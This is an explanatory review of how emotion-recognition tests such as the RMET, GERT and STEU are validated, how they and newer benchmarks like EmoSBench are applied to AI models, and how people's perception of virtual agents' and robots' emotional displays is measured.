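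Schlegel and colleagues would have rejected that clip, because they kept only clips for which the most common answer was the emotion the actor had been told to show. The Taiwanese DANVA-2 items in *Unraveling the Link Between Trauma and Problematic Alcohol Use Over Time* met a stricter standard of at least 80 per cent agreement on the intended emotion. This filtering makes the intended emotion match the majority answer, but it removes expressions that people often misread, which are common in real conversations. Kim and colleagues also treated the actor's intended emotion as the right answer, except on one item, where they switched to a different answer because it correlated better with scores on the rest of the test.

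*Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared the answers of 21 emotion experts and 2,112 other people on the original MSCEIT. The two groups favoured many of the same answers, which suggests that for many items it may not matter much whether the key comes from experts or the majority. This agreement doesn't show that either group knew what the people in the pictures felt. The experts agreed with one another more than the other group did, especially on questions where research gives clearer answers, such as those about perceiving emotions. For the MSCEIT 2, a panel of emotion researchers designed a new scoring system. The STEU's key also depends on expertise, but its designers took the answers from a theory about which events cause which emotions.

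Some test questions have a factual answer. *Is Technology Enhancing or Hindering Interpersonal Communication?* describes a test of workplace perception in which test-takers watch six people enter a room for a meeting and say which one leads the team. Answers about feelings are harder to check because the best available evidence is usually the person's own account.

### Whether the RMET measures one ability

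Testers add up the 36 answers on the RMET and treat the total as a measure of one ability. If that is right, people who do well on one photograph should tend to do well on the others. Higgins and colleagues checked this in nine existing non-clinical datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each. All the participants had taken the full test in English. They came from universities, science festivals, paid online panels, a research website and a link in a *New York Times* article.

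Higgins and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to test two models. In one, a single ability underlies all 36 answers. In the other, three related abilities do, one each for positive, negative and neutral expressions, and at least 170 studies have scored these separately. They judged each model partly by its comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are uncorrelated. Researchers usually want a CFI above 0.95. The single-ability model scored 0.46 to 0.86, and the three-ability model did only slightly better, at 0.48 to 0.88. The supposed abilities for negative and neutral expressions also correlated at 0.88 or more in every dataset, so there was little reason to separate them.

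Two other measures of fit, RMSEA and SRMR, looked acceptable for the single-ability model in seven of the nine datasets. Both measure how far the model's predicted correlations are from the observed ones. If nearly all the correlations are close to zero, even a bad model's predictions will be close, so these results are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. Weak correlations also lower the CFI, so the low CFI values don't by themselves prove that the model is bad.

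The weak correlations are the more basic problem. The average correlation between two items was below 0.15 in seven datasets, and in eight datasets at least one pair of items correlated negatively. Getting one photograph right is therefore a poor predictor of getting another right. Higgins and colleagues also searched for other groupings of items without fixing them in advance, but found none that made sense across datasets. For example, the item "accusing" grouped with mostly positive items in some datasets and mostly negative ones in others.

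Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 across nine datasets and fell below 0.70, the conventional minimum, in three of them. But alpha is hard to interpret here because it assumes that every item measures the same ability about equally well, and the factor analysis gave little support for that. The test also has enough items for alpha to reach 0.70 even if they correlate at only 0.06 on average.

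Participants who clicked at random could have weakened the correlations, and only three of the studies used attention checks to remove them. One of those three had some of the best results, but the other two were similar to the rest. On eight easy items, more than three-quarters of participants in every dataset chose the right answer, which would be unlikely if many were guessing.

Some items also failed the rules the designers had used to select them. In each of the six datasets with enough detail to check, more than a quarter of people chose the same "wrong" answer on two to four items. Item 10, "cautious", broke at least one rule in all six. The problem can be worse in other countries. Researchers in China changed the right answer to one item after more than 60 per cent of participants chose a supposedly wrong word and fewer than 30 per cent chose the target.

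These nine samples were mostly white and came largely from the United States, Britain and Canada, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. In an earlier review of 1,461 studies that used the RMET, Higgins and other colleagues found that only 37 per cent reported any evidence about its reliability or validity, and that evidence was often weak. Only 13 studies examined whether the items measure one ability or several, and all 13 left out information needed to judge the model's fit, found the fit unacceptable, or both.

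### Reading emotions or knowing words

Answering an RMET item requires knowing words such as "despondent" and "pensive". In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) found a set of ten items that came closer to measuring a single ability, and tested it on two groups of Americans. Scores correlated with vocabulary at 0.49 in one group and 0.62 in the other. They should have correlated more strongly with scores on the DANVA faces, which also test emotion reading, but those correlations were only 0.34 and 0.29. Choosing more consistent items therefore did not produce a purer test of emotion reading.

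The four words also guide people towards an answer they would not have thought of. Higgins and colleagues cite an experiment in which people described the mental state in the same photographs without being given any words. Fewer than 10 per cent of the descriptions resembled the official answer, and only about 40 per cent matched it as positive, negative or neutral. People may therefore solve some items partly by elimination. If three of the words clearly don't fit, they can choose the fourth without recognising that mental state in the eyes.

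Hard words in emotion-reading tests only partly explain why scores on them are related to vocabulary. Hendel and Brysbaert gave 227 participants the GERT-S, the STEU, the multiracial RMET and SEE-48, a newer test with photographs of eyes and six simple labels, such as "anger" and "fear". Scores on all four grouped with scores on vocabulary and general knowledge tests, and did so again in nearly all of 500 simulated repetitions. Since SEE-48 needs almost no vocabulary, something broader must be involved, perhaps general intelligence or a willingness to concentrate on tests.

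Scores on the same four tests showed no relation to how empathic people considered themselves, how satisfied they were with their lives and relationships, or how much they liked the idea of working with people. People with higher GERT-S scores tended to be somewhat less socially confident (a correlation of −0.30). All of these comparisons relied on self-reports, and people may be poor judges of their own social skills, but the results still count against treating a high score as a sign of being good with people.

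### The case for the tests

RMET scores are fairly stable over time. Fernández-Abascal, Cabello and colleagues (2013), in *Test-retest reliability of the 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes' test*, gave a Spanish version to 358 students twice, a year apart. The average was 27.2 both times, and the agreement between each person's two scores was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random clicking could not produce that result, but stability doesn't show what the test measures, because vocabulary is also stable from year to year. Individual scores usually changed by up to about six points in either direction, which is large when most averages fall between 24 and 28. The RMET is therefore better suited to comparing groups, where these fluctuations mostly cancel out, than to judging one person.

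Group differences are the second argument for the validity of these tests. Olderbak and colleagues report averages of 26.2 to 30.9 for the original comparison groups and 21.9 for people with Asperger's syndrome or high-functioning autism, who often have difficulty with social communication. People with schizophrenia also tend to score lower than others. A valid test of emotion reading should find such differences, but so might a test of something else on which the groups differ. In the MiniPONS study of schizophrenia, after the researchers controlled for education and working memory, patients scored clearly lower only when the recordings included a voice, not when they showed only the face or body. In *Facial emotion recognition in autistic adult females correlates with alexithymia, not autism*, GERT-S scores were related to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, and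 not to autism.

In their 2024 reply to the review of 1,461 studies, Murphy and Hall put most weight on correlations with other tests. They calculated that the RMET correlates at about 0.4 with other emotion-recognition tests, and Hendel and Brysbaert cite a correlation of 0.5 between the GERT and the STEU. These correlations are good evidence that the tests have something in common, even though their materials range from photographs to written stories. The evidence that they share emotion reading in particular is weaker, because the GERT also correlates at about 0.4 with vocabulary and with reasoning, and the STEU at about 0.5 with vocabulary.

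The criticism applies more to some tests than to others. Schlegel and colleagues checked the structure of the GERT while building it. A model with one general ability, plus smaller links between similar emotions such as irritation and anger, fitted well, and the full test had a reliability of 0.92. The shorter GERT-S is less reliable, with an alpha of 0.71 in Hendel and Brysbaert's sample and 0.63 in *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals*. A GERT score is thus easier to interpret as a measure of one ability than an RMET score, but it is still linked to vocabulary and reasoning.

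The designers of the MSCEIT do not regard such links as a flaw, because they consider emotional intelligence a branch of general intelligence and expect it to correlate with other branches, such as verbal and spatial ability. On that view, an emotion test is worthwhile if it predicts how well people get on with others more accurately than an ordinary intelligence test does. The evidence on this is mixed. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis in which people who judged others more accurately also had better social skills and relationships. A later study gave police officers a recognition test made from body-camera footage and found that those with higher scores had used force less often over 18 months. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the officers' shifts and precincts, so officers with low scores may have worked at times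 or in places where force was used more often.

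## Giving human emotion tests to AI systems

A person taking the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (RMET) looks at a photograph of someone's eyes and clicks one of four words. An AI model receives the photograph and the words in a prompt, and it may reply with a word, a paragraph or a refusal. So before giving a human test to a model, researchers have to decide how to word the prompt, how often to repeat the test, how to score a reply that contains no answer, and which people to compare the model with.

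### Turning a test into prompts

Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, gave the RMET and its multiracial version to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. Each prompt contained one photograph, a question about what emotion the eyes showed, and the four answer words, labelled (a) to (d). The photographs and words stayed in their published order, as in the human test, so the results don't show whether the model favours certain positions in a list. GPT-4o had access to its earlier answers within a run of the test but not to those from other runs, so each run corresponded roughly to one participant.

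A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Strachan and colleagues ran the RMET 25 times with the photographs upright and 25 times with them upside down, and ran the multiracial test 200 times each way. Repetition gives a more precise score for one model, but the runs can't be treated as a sample of different people. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's scores over 100 runs of the RMET had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 14 points among people.

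GPT-4o sometimes replied that it couldn't tell the emotion from the eyes alone, whereas the online form required human participants to pick a word. Strachan and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's refusals as missing, and they discarded and repeated the few runs that contained only refusals. The way refusals are scored can change the result a lot. If a model answers 30 of the 36 items and gets 27 right, it scores 90 per cent when refusals are left out and 75 per cent when they count as wrong. Declining to judge a stranger's mood from a strip of face may be sensible, but it earns no credit on the test.

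For their human comparison, Strachan and colleagues recruited 51 people for the RMET and 400 for the multiracial test. They excluded anyone using a phone or tablet, because participants could easily rotate the device to see the upside-down faces the right way up. Akben and colleagues instead reused published scores from 17,680 people on the RMET and 9,295 on the multiracial test. Reusing scores is cheaper and gives much larger samples, but the people may have had different instructions or different reasons for taking the test.

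### GPT-4o on photographs of eyes

In Akben and colleagues' runs without examples, GPT-4o averaged 89 per cent on the RMET, against 71 per cent for people, and 81 per cent on the multiracial test, against 62 per cent. When the prompt included ten photographs from the same test with their correct answers, the averages rose to 91 and 85 per cent. Copying those ten answers would alone add about 3 points on the first test and 5 on the second, so the rise is not evidence that the examples taught the model anything about faces.

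GPT-4o beat most people on the RMET, but its best run scored 97 per cent, while at least one person got all 36 items right. Akben and colleagues' conclusion that it surpasses "any individual" is therefore too strong.

Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o outperformed people on upright faces but did worse than people when the photographs were upside down. On the RMET, people's accuracy fell by about 15 per cent and GPT-4o's by more than 50 per cent. On the multiracial test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o was more accurate on White faces than on other faces, whereas people showed no significant difference.

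Akben and colleagues then drew random groups of 5 to 90 people, scored each group on its most common answer to each item, and did the same with groups of GPT-4o runs. They estimated that human groups scored 99.8 per cent on the RMET and 96.0 per cent on the multiracial test, compared with 95.9 and 92.4 per cent for GPT-4o groups. Groups that mixed people with a smaller number of GPT-4o runs scored slightly higher than either, at 99.9 per cent on the RMET and 97.1 per cent on the multiracial test.

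Voting improves a group's answers because people make different mistakes. If 70 per cent of a large group choose the right word and the rest are spread over three wrong ones, the right word wins easily. GPT-4o tends to make the same mistakes in every run, so extra votes rarely change the outcome. Akben and colleagues compare running the model many times to asking one person repeatedly.

The human groups' near-perfect RMET score is partly circular because the answer key comes from majority opinion. A big enough group should score close to 100 per cent whether or not the majority reads the eyes correctly. The multiracial test is a fairer comparison because its key mostly follows the actors' intentions. Human groups still led by 3.6 points on that test, so the scoring method doesn't explain their whole advantage.

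### Six models on five written tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five written tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The models averaged 81 per cent, ranging from 76 for Gemini to 84 for ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek. People averaged 56 per cent in the tests' original validation studies.

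Of the five tests, the STEU covers understanding emotions and the STEM covers managing them. In the GEMOK-Blends, test-takers read a longer story and choose the pair of emotions the character feels. The other two are parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which is set in the workplace. In the Regulation part, test-takers choose two of four thoughts they would have in an upsetting situation. In the Management part, they choose what they would do about someone else's emotion.

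Schlegel and colleagues later gave the same tests to 467 new people, as part of a study of test-writing, though they used short forms of the STEM and STEU. These people averaged 62 per cent:

| Test | Expected score from guessing | Six models | Original human sample | Later human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 25% | 78% | 52% | 69% (short form) |
| STEU | 20% | 78% | 60% | 63% (short form) |
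| GEMOK-Blends | 20% | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| GECo Regulation | 50% | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| GECo Management | 20% | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The models still score higher, but their lead shrinks from 25 points to about 19. On the STEM it shrinks from 26 points to 9, although this may just be because the short form has easier items.

People score barely above chance on GECo Regulation, probably because the test asks how they would react. In one item, your boss criticises you for neglecting other work just after you have finished an important project. Someone who honestly answers that they would blame themselves loses points, even if they know a healthier way to think about it. A model can get full marks by picking the healthiest thoughts on the list, which requires knowing how to cope with emotions but not having them. The human score reflects habits as well as knowledge, so the human and model scores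 on this test aren't directly comparable.

The published effect sizes also exaggerate the difference. Schlegel and colleagues compared 60 runs (ten for each of six models) with 112 to 200 people per test, as if each run were a separate test-taker. On the STEM, this gave a gap of about four standard deviations. Runs of the same model vary very little, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes the gap look bigger. The gap in percentage points is easier to interpret.

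The written tests are good evidence that these models can identify which situations usually cause which emotions. In one sample item from the study's plain-language summary, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Alex suddenly feels fear while walking home, and the correct explanation is footsteps in a dark alley rather than laughter or forgotten office keys. The summary concludes that cognitive empathy "appears well within their capabilities", but notes that feelings in real conversation are often more ambiguous. The sample item names the emotion and lists possible causes, but an agent would have to infer both from a user who says "I'm fine, it's only a job" in a shaking voice.

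### EmoSBench

Some researchers borrow the theory behind a human test and write new items. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its spoken benchmark, EmoSBench, on the four-branch model of emotional intelligence, which also underlies the MSCEIT. Of its ten tasks, two cover perceiving emotions, two understanding how they change and what caused them, two using them in thinking and planning, and four managing them, for example by softening bad news or calming an angry user. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the dialogues in English and Chinese, and a speech synthesiser voiced them. Five experts then selected about 4,000 samples.

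The model being tested doesn't talk to the user. It hears the user's words and somebody else's reply, and it grades the reply from 1 to 4. In one example, a user says in neutral words that they have just read the feedback from a job interview, but they speak slowly and sob. The four possible replies are:

| Grade | Reply | Tone of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Notices the sobbing, asks whether the result was disappointing and suggests a rest | Gentle |
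| 3 | Remarks that the user's voice seems sad | Neutral |
| 2 | Mistakes the trembling for excitement and congratulates the user | Excited |
| 1 | Asks about the salary and start date | Neutral |

A model gets a point only if its grade exactly matches the official one. If the official grade is 4, answers of 3 and 1 both earn nothing. A low score therefore shows that a model often disagrees with the official grades, but not by how much.

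Six graduate students averaged 86.0 per cent, GPT-4o-Audio scored 52.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0, and random answers scored 26.4. GPT-4o-Audio's best score was 76.3 per cent, on connecting an emotion with something the user had said earlier, where the words help. It scored 40.0 per cent when the words were neutral and the emotion was in the voice.

One of the tasks is close to the example of the user who has lost a job. The user agrees to a plan in words but sounds hesitant, and a good reply responds to the hesitation. None of the human batteries includes a task like this. People graded 82.0 per cent of the replies correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34.0 per cent for GPT-4o-Audio.

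Wang and colleagues also built EmoS, a model trained specifically to grade replies. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that scored 37.2 per cent, and trained it on about 70,000 graded examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that earn more reward. The reward for a grade that is *d* points away from the official one is:

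reward = 2 × e^(−2*d*) if *d* is less than 3, and 0 if *d* is 3

An exact match earns a reward of 2, a grade one point off earns 0.27, and a grade two points off earns 0.04. This discourages the model from giving middling grades to avoid large errors. A second reward depends on whether another AI model rates the reasoning as sound.

EmoS scored 83.8 per cent on EmoSBench, almost as high as the students. But DeepSeek-R1 had written both the training examples and the test, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may have helped EmoS. They therefore collected 531 more examples from YouTube conversations, keeping only those that at least three of four annotators graded the same. EmoS dropped to 62.9 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 43.3 and GPT-4o-Audio to 36.0, so real recordings are harder for all of them. EmoS is still the best of the models tested, but its score fell the most,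 and it is far less reliable on real speech than on EmoSBench.

### Text, image, audio and video

*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has 13 tasks, with items taken from existing collections of video, speech and song. Three graduate students relabelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label. Gemini-3.0-Pro had the highest average score, 70.5, followed by GPT-5.2 with 66.5, while random answers scored 25.4. The two models are the newest in any of the studies here, but both already have successors, so current models may well score higher.

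The individual tasks show how much a score depends on the channels available. In the speech task, a model has to identify which of eight emotions an actor is expressing in a video clip. Gemini-3.0-Pro got 72.1 per cent with picture and sound. Qwen2-Audio, a much smaller model that can't process video, got 71.7 per cent from the sound alone. GPT-5.2 received no sound and still got 59.4 per cent, so a model can do fairly well at "speech emotion recognition" without any audio. On sarcasm, where guessing gives about 50 per cent, Qwen2-Audio got only 53.3 per cent and Gemini-3.0-Pro got 85.6 per cent. A model can evidently be good at recognising acted emotions in a voice but poor at detecting sarcasm.

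Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length before answering averaged 53.9, compared with 60.1 for the ordinary version. Hu and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend more on perception than on long reasoning.

*EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models accept false statements about emotion. Most of its 2,742 yes-or-no questions are arranged in pairs. For a recording of a sad speaker, one question might be whether the speaker sounds sad and the other whether the speaker sounds cheerful. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always saying yes scores zero and guessing at random scores 25 per cent on average. Some pairs test facts from a psychology textbook, and others concern the emotions in written reviews, images, speech or video.

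Gemini-2.5-Pro answered about 70 per cent of the true-version questions and 68 per cent of the false-version questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 44 per cent of the pairs. Qwen2.5-Omni got 53 and 63 per cent of the separate questions right but only 19 per cent of the pairs, less than the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each question. In most pairs it got exactly one question right, as a model would if it gave the same answer to both. Average accuracy on the separate questions would not show this. Across 38 models, Xing and colleagues found better performance on textbook knowledge than on perceiving emotions in actual material. The high scores on the STEU and STEM fit this pattern, since those tests also depend on knowledge about emotions.

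### Memorised answers

The RMET has more than 8,000 citations, and anyone can download the full STEM and STEU from a journal's website. A model's training data may therefore have included the items, and perhaps the answers. The most direct control is to use items written after the model was trained.

The multiracial RMET is a rough control for memorization in GPT-4o because it first appeared online in April 2024, after the October 2023 date OpenAI gives for the end of the model's training data. If GPT-4o had done well on the original RMET mainly by remembering it, its lead over people should have shrunk on the new test. In Akben and colleagues' runs without examples, the lead was 18 points on the old test and 19 on the new one. This is good evidence that memory was not the main reason for GPT-4o's success, though it relies on OpenAI's stated date. Models trained since April 2024 may have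 seen the new test, so it can't serve as a control for them.

Researchers could use AI to write new test items more quickly. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios for the five written tests, and human raters found 88 per cent of them not very similar to any original. On average, people found the new tests about as hard as the old ones, but scores varied widely between tests. People scored 93 per cent on the new STEM, which makes it too easy to be useful, and 47 per cent on the new GEMOK-Blends. ChatGPT-4 also wrote the answer key, so a low human score could mean either that an item is difficult or that its official answer is wrong. Researchers therefore need to test the new items on people before using them to score a model.

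An easier control is to reword old items, changing the names and setting but keeping the emotional situation. If a model's score falls sharply, it was probably relying on familiar wording.

### Answers that don't need the picture

A model might also work out the answer from the words. The multiracial RMET uses 40 different words, but only 17 of them are ever the right answer, and some right answers appear more than once with the same three alternatives. Anyone who learned which words tend to be right could score well without looking at the eyes. Testers can check for this by removing the photographs and asking the model to choose anyway. A score well above the 25 per cent expected by chance would mean that the model can get some answers from the words alone. For a spoken test, the equivalent is to provide only a transcript.

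Testing with upside-down photographs is a partial substitute for this check. If GPT-4o had relied only on the words, inverting the photographs would not have changed its score, so the large drop shows that the pictures affected its answers. The drop doesn't show that GPT-4o reads upright faces as people do, because OpenAI warns that its models have trouble with rotated images in general, and a model that had memorised the photographs might also fail to recognise them upside down.

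### Whether a human score means the same for a machine

A person's score on an emotion test is useful only if it predicts how they deal with emotions elsewhere. The evidence that it does is mixed, and evidence from people doesn't necessarily apply to models. For example, RMET scores partly depend on vocabulary, and language models have large vocabularies. Strachan and colleagues reduced this advantage by letting people look up the RMET's words. GPT-4o also outperformed people on the multiracial test, which uses simpler words, so vocabulary can't fully explain its performance.

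GPT-4o scored high on the RMET, which uses photographs of eyes, but its audio version scored more than 30 points below people on EmoSBench. The tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat an RMET score as a measure of a model's general ability to read emotions. A better approach would be to give many models several kinds of test and see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. People should take the same items under the same instructions, so that researchers don't have to rely on averages from old studies.

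Mistakes can also show differences that don't appear in a total score. When people misread the "threatening" faces, they tended to choose "angry", whether the photographs were upright or upside down. GPT-4o also chose "angry" when it misread the upright faces, but when it misread the upside-down ones it consistently chose "scared", the mistake people made least often. Its errors clustered on particular wrong answers much more than people's did, even when Strachan and colleagues compared it with groups of people who had the same average score. A consistent mistake matters more in practice than a random one, because asking the model again won't correct it.

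Some of this clustering could come from a preference for certain positions in the list, since the order of the options never changed. Shuffling the options between runs would show whether GPT-4o keeps choosing "scared" wherever the word appears, which would mean it is misreading the face, or keeps choosing (c), which would mean it is responding to the position. A position preference can't explain why its mistakes changed when the photographs were turned upside down, because the options stayed in the same order.

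Using several models doesn't remove the problem of shared mistakes. On the written tests, the same items tended to be hard for all six models (agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The models' results correlated at only 0.46 with people's, so items that were easy for people were often, but not always, easy for the models.

### Why recognition is not expression

In all of these tests, a model chooses a label, an action or a grade, and never has to show an emotion itself. A voice assistant could label the user's shaking voice "sad", pick the kindest of five written responses, and then speak its own reply in a cheerful voice. EmoS can mark down a reply for sounding mechanical, but that grade doesn't measure how EmoS would sound if it had to reply. Finding out what an agent conveys requires showing people its face, or playing them its voice, and asking what emotion they perceive.

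## Asking people to identify the emotion an agent displays

Researchers can test an agent's emotional expression by adapting a test of how well people read emotions. People try to identify the emotions the agent displays, and their answers are used to score the agent rather than the people. If most viewers mistake a virtual human's sad face for a bored one, its designers need to change the face.

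### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses which emotions the agent will display. Taylor, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *High-fidelity avatars for behavior and cognition research in virtual environments*, used the six that most studies of faces use: happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust and anger. Using the same six makes the results easy to compare with those for human faces. But they leave out concern and sympathy, and they include disgust, which an agent rarely needs to show when listening to someone who has, for example, lost a job.

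A test needs several displays of each emotion, because people recognise some much more often than others. In *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots* (2025), people recognised one of a robot's two "love" animations more than 80 per cent of the time, but the other only 40 to 55 per cent.

The agent's words shouldn't reveal the emotion people are asked to identify. If a virtual human says "I'm so sorry about your job", viewers can choose "sad" without looking at its face. *Automated capture and transfer of human facial expressions to humanoid robots* (Schwarz, Spanknebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that people identified a humanoid robot's emotions better when it moved and spoke than in still pictures. But the robot's sentences were meant to convey the emotion, so the improvement may have come from the words. A tester can avoid this problem by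 using neutral or meaningless speech, as the human tests do. *Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects* (2023) compared how people judged emotion in normal, nonsense, shuffled and reversed speech.

When testing one channel, testers also need to mask the others. To test the virtual human's face, they can mute the sound and hide its hands. In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026) showed 100 people short clips of Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a movable head and antennae but no facial expressions. People identified its anger 82 per cent of the time, but the clips had sound, so it is unclear how much the movement contributed.

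Human expressions provide a baseline for judging how well people recognise an agent's. Taylor and colleagues made virtual copies of four real people and asked 28 students to label the expressions of the copies and of the same people in photographs. The students recognised 68 per cent of the virtual displays of fear and 81 per cent of the photographed ones. Fear is evidently hard to read even on a human face, so the virtual faces explain only some of the errors. The comparison is rough because the virtual faces moved and appeared in a headset for about three seconds, while the photographs stayed on a screen until the student answered.

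A poor human baseline can make an agent look good. In Schwarz and colleagues' study, 58 per cent of people identified fear on the robot's face, but only 45 per cent identified it on the human face. Taylor and colleagues also used a published set of posed photographs, and their students identified fear in 92 per cent of those, so Schwarz and colleagues' photograph of a human was probably a weak example of fear.

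Participants then see the displays in random order, label each one and rate its intensity. Intensity matters because a face can be recognisably sad but much too sad for the occasion. Testers can also change one feature at a time to see what affects intensity. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a robot arm reaching towards an object. Of 55 people, 54 thought the arm looked more hesitant when it drew back five times than when it drew back once. Making the arm shiver more had little effect, and 30 people thought both versions looked equally fearful.

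### Confusion matrices and the unbiased hit rate

A confusion matrix shows which labels people chose for each intended emotion. Suppose one viewer watches 80 silent clips of the virtual human, 20 for each of four emotions:

| Intended emotion | Called sad | Called worried | Called bored | Called happy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Worried | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
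| Bored | 11 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Happy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 80 |

Each row shows how the viewer read one kind of display. The viewer called 16 of the 20 sad displays "sad", a raw hit rate of 0.80. But the "sad" column shows that the viewer used that label 40 times in total, including for more than half of the worried and bored displays. Despite the high hit rate, the viewer could hardly tell the virtual human's sadness from its worry or boredom.

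Wagner, in *On measuring performance in category judgment studies of nonverbal behavior* (1993), proposed the unbiased hit rate to deal with this problem:

unbiased hit rate = hits² / (number of displays of that emotion × total uses of that label)

For sadness, the unbiased rate is 16² / (20 × 40) = 0.32. This is the share of sad displays that the viewer called "sad" (16/20) multiplied by the share of "sad" answers that were right (16/40). A viewer scores 1 only by using the label for every sad display and for nothing else. For happiness, the unbiased rate is 18² / (20 × 18) = 0.90, the same as the raw rate, because the viewer never called any other display "happy". The gap between the two emotions is 10 percentage points in the raw rates and 58 in the unbiased rates.

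The correction also matters with real data. For human faces, *Recognizing Emotions through Facial Expressions* reports that anger fell from a raw rate of 67.7 per cent to an unbiased rate of 55.9, while happiness fell only from 96.8 to 93.2. The percentages above for Reachy Mini, the humanoid robot and the virtual copies are all raw rates, so they don't account for how often people used the same label for other displays.

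An unbiased rate must be compared with its own chance level. If the viewer in the example had given the same 40 "sad" answers at random, about 10 would have fallen on sad displays, giving an unbiased rate of 10² / (20 × 40) = 0.125. The actual rate of 0.32 is better than chance but still poor. *DAVID* (2017), a study of computer-altered emotional voices, calculated a separate chance level for each listener because people differ in how often they use each label.

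The unbiased rate doesn't show why a viewer overuses a label. The virtual human might have a drooping mouth that makes it look sad all the time, or the viewer might say "sad" whenever they are unsure. If the same viewer overuses "sad" for the virtual human but not for the human faces in the baseline, the virtual human's face is the more likely cause.

The emotions people confuse can also suggest what to fix. In *Recognition Profile of Emotions in Natural and Virtual Faces* (2008), people mostly mistook virtual disgust for anger, possibly because the virtual faces of the time couldn't wrinkle properly at the base of the nose.

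### Labels, free descriptions and sliders

Forced choice, in which people pick an emotion from a set list, is easy to score and the most common method. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, cite a review in which 83 of 87 studies used it. They object that the list limits what people can say and that people may learn from it what to see. With this method, people agree on the expected answers even when the emotions and expressions are made up.

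In free labelling, viewers use their own words. Bector and colleagues asked for free descriptions of the robot arm's movements before showing a list of options, so that the list couldn't influence the descriptions. The most common word for the hesitant movement was "confused", which wasn't on the list. When the list appeared, 34 of the 55 people chose "hesitant". They could have chosen "other" and written "confused", but evidently most were willing to accept the nearest label listed. All four movements also played side by side, so people could have matched some of them to labels by elimination.

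Free labelling is harder to score than a forced choice. Viewers might call the virtual human's sad face "gloomy", "tired" or "sorry for me", and the tester has to decide which answers count as "sad". The score depends on how strict that rule is, so testers should fix it before they see the answers. "Sorry for me" is especially informative for a test of empathy, but a forced choice between basic emotions would not reveal it.

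A third method asks people to rate valence (how pleasant the emotion seems) and arousal (how much energy it has). Rogel and colleagues used both labels and sliders. People chose the exact emotion for 30.5 per cent of Reachy Mini's displays, compared with about 5 per cent expected from random guessing among the 20 emotion labels. Of their labels, 65.9 per cent had the right valence and 67.8 per cent the right arousal, but guessing would give about 50 per cent for each. The higher percentages therefore don't mean that the robot conveyed valence and arousal especially well.

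Sliders can hide mistakes that matter for empathy. Sadness and boredom are both unpleasant and low in energy, so a viewer who thought the virtual human was bored by the user's news might give it the same ratings as one who saw sadness. The wording of the scale can also mislead people. For Reachy Mini's sadness, 98 per cent of people chose a label for an unpleasant, low-arousal emotion, but only 19 per cent put the arousal slider in the lower half. The upper end of the slider was labelled "intense", so people may have rated the sadness as intense without thinking it was energetic.

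With any of these methods, the question should make clear whether it is about the agent's emotion or the viewer's. *Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception* (2025) asked people what a cartoon banana, a raccoon and a human character were expressing, and what the displays made them feel. People tended to read the characters' disgust as happiness, and seeing it had a positive effect on their own mood. The four people who reported their own feelings gave very similar answers about the disgust displays, so strong agreement among viewers doesn't show that a display conveyed what its designer intended.

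### Whether faces reveal emotion at all

Inferring anger from a scowl requires that angry people usually scowl and that other people rarely do. Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies of adults, children and people born blind, and found too little evidence for either condition. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett put the average at only about 25 per cent of the time. Scowls can also mean other things, and viewers given a suitable story will describe a scowling person as "determined" or "puzzled".

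*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive expressions.

Other evidence gives more support to reading emotions from faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) recorded people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial reaction to a video accurately predicted the average feeling that people reported. But individuals varied a lot, and averaging over many people removes much of that variation. An agent talking to one user has only one face to read, so this result does little to answer Barrett and colleagues' objection.

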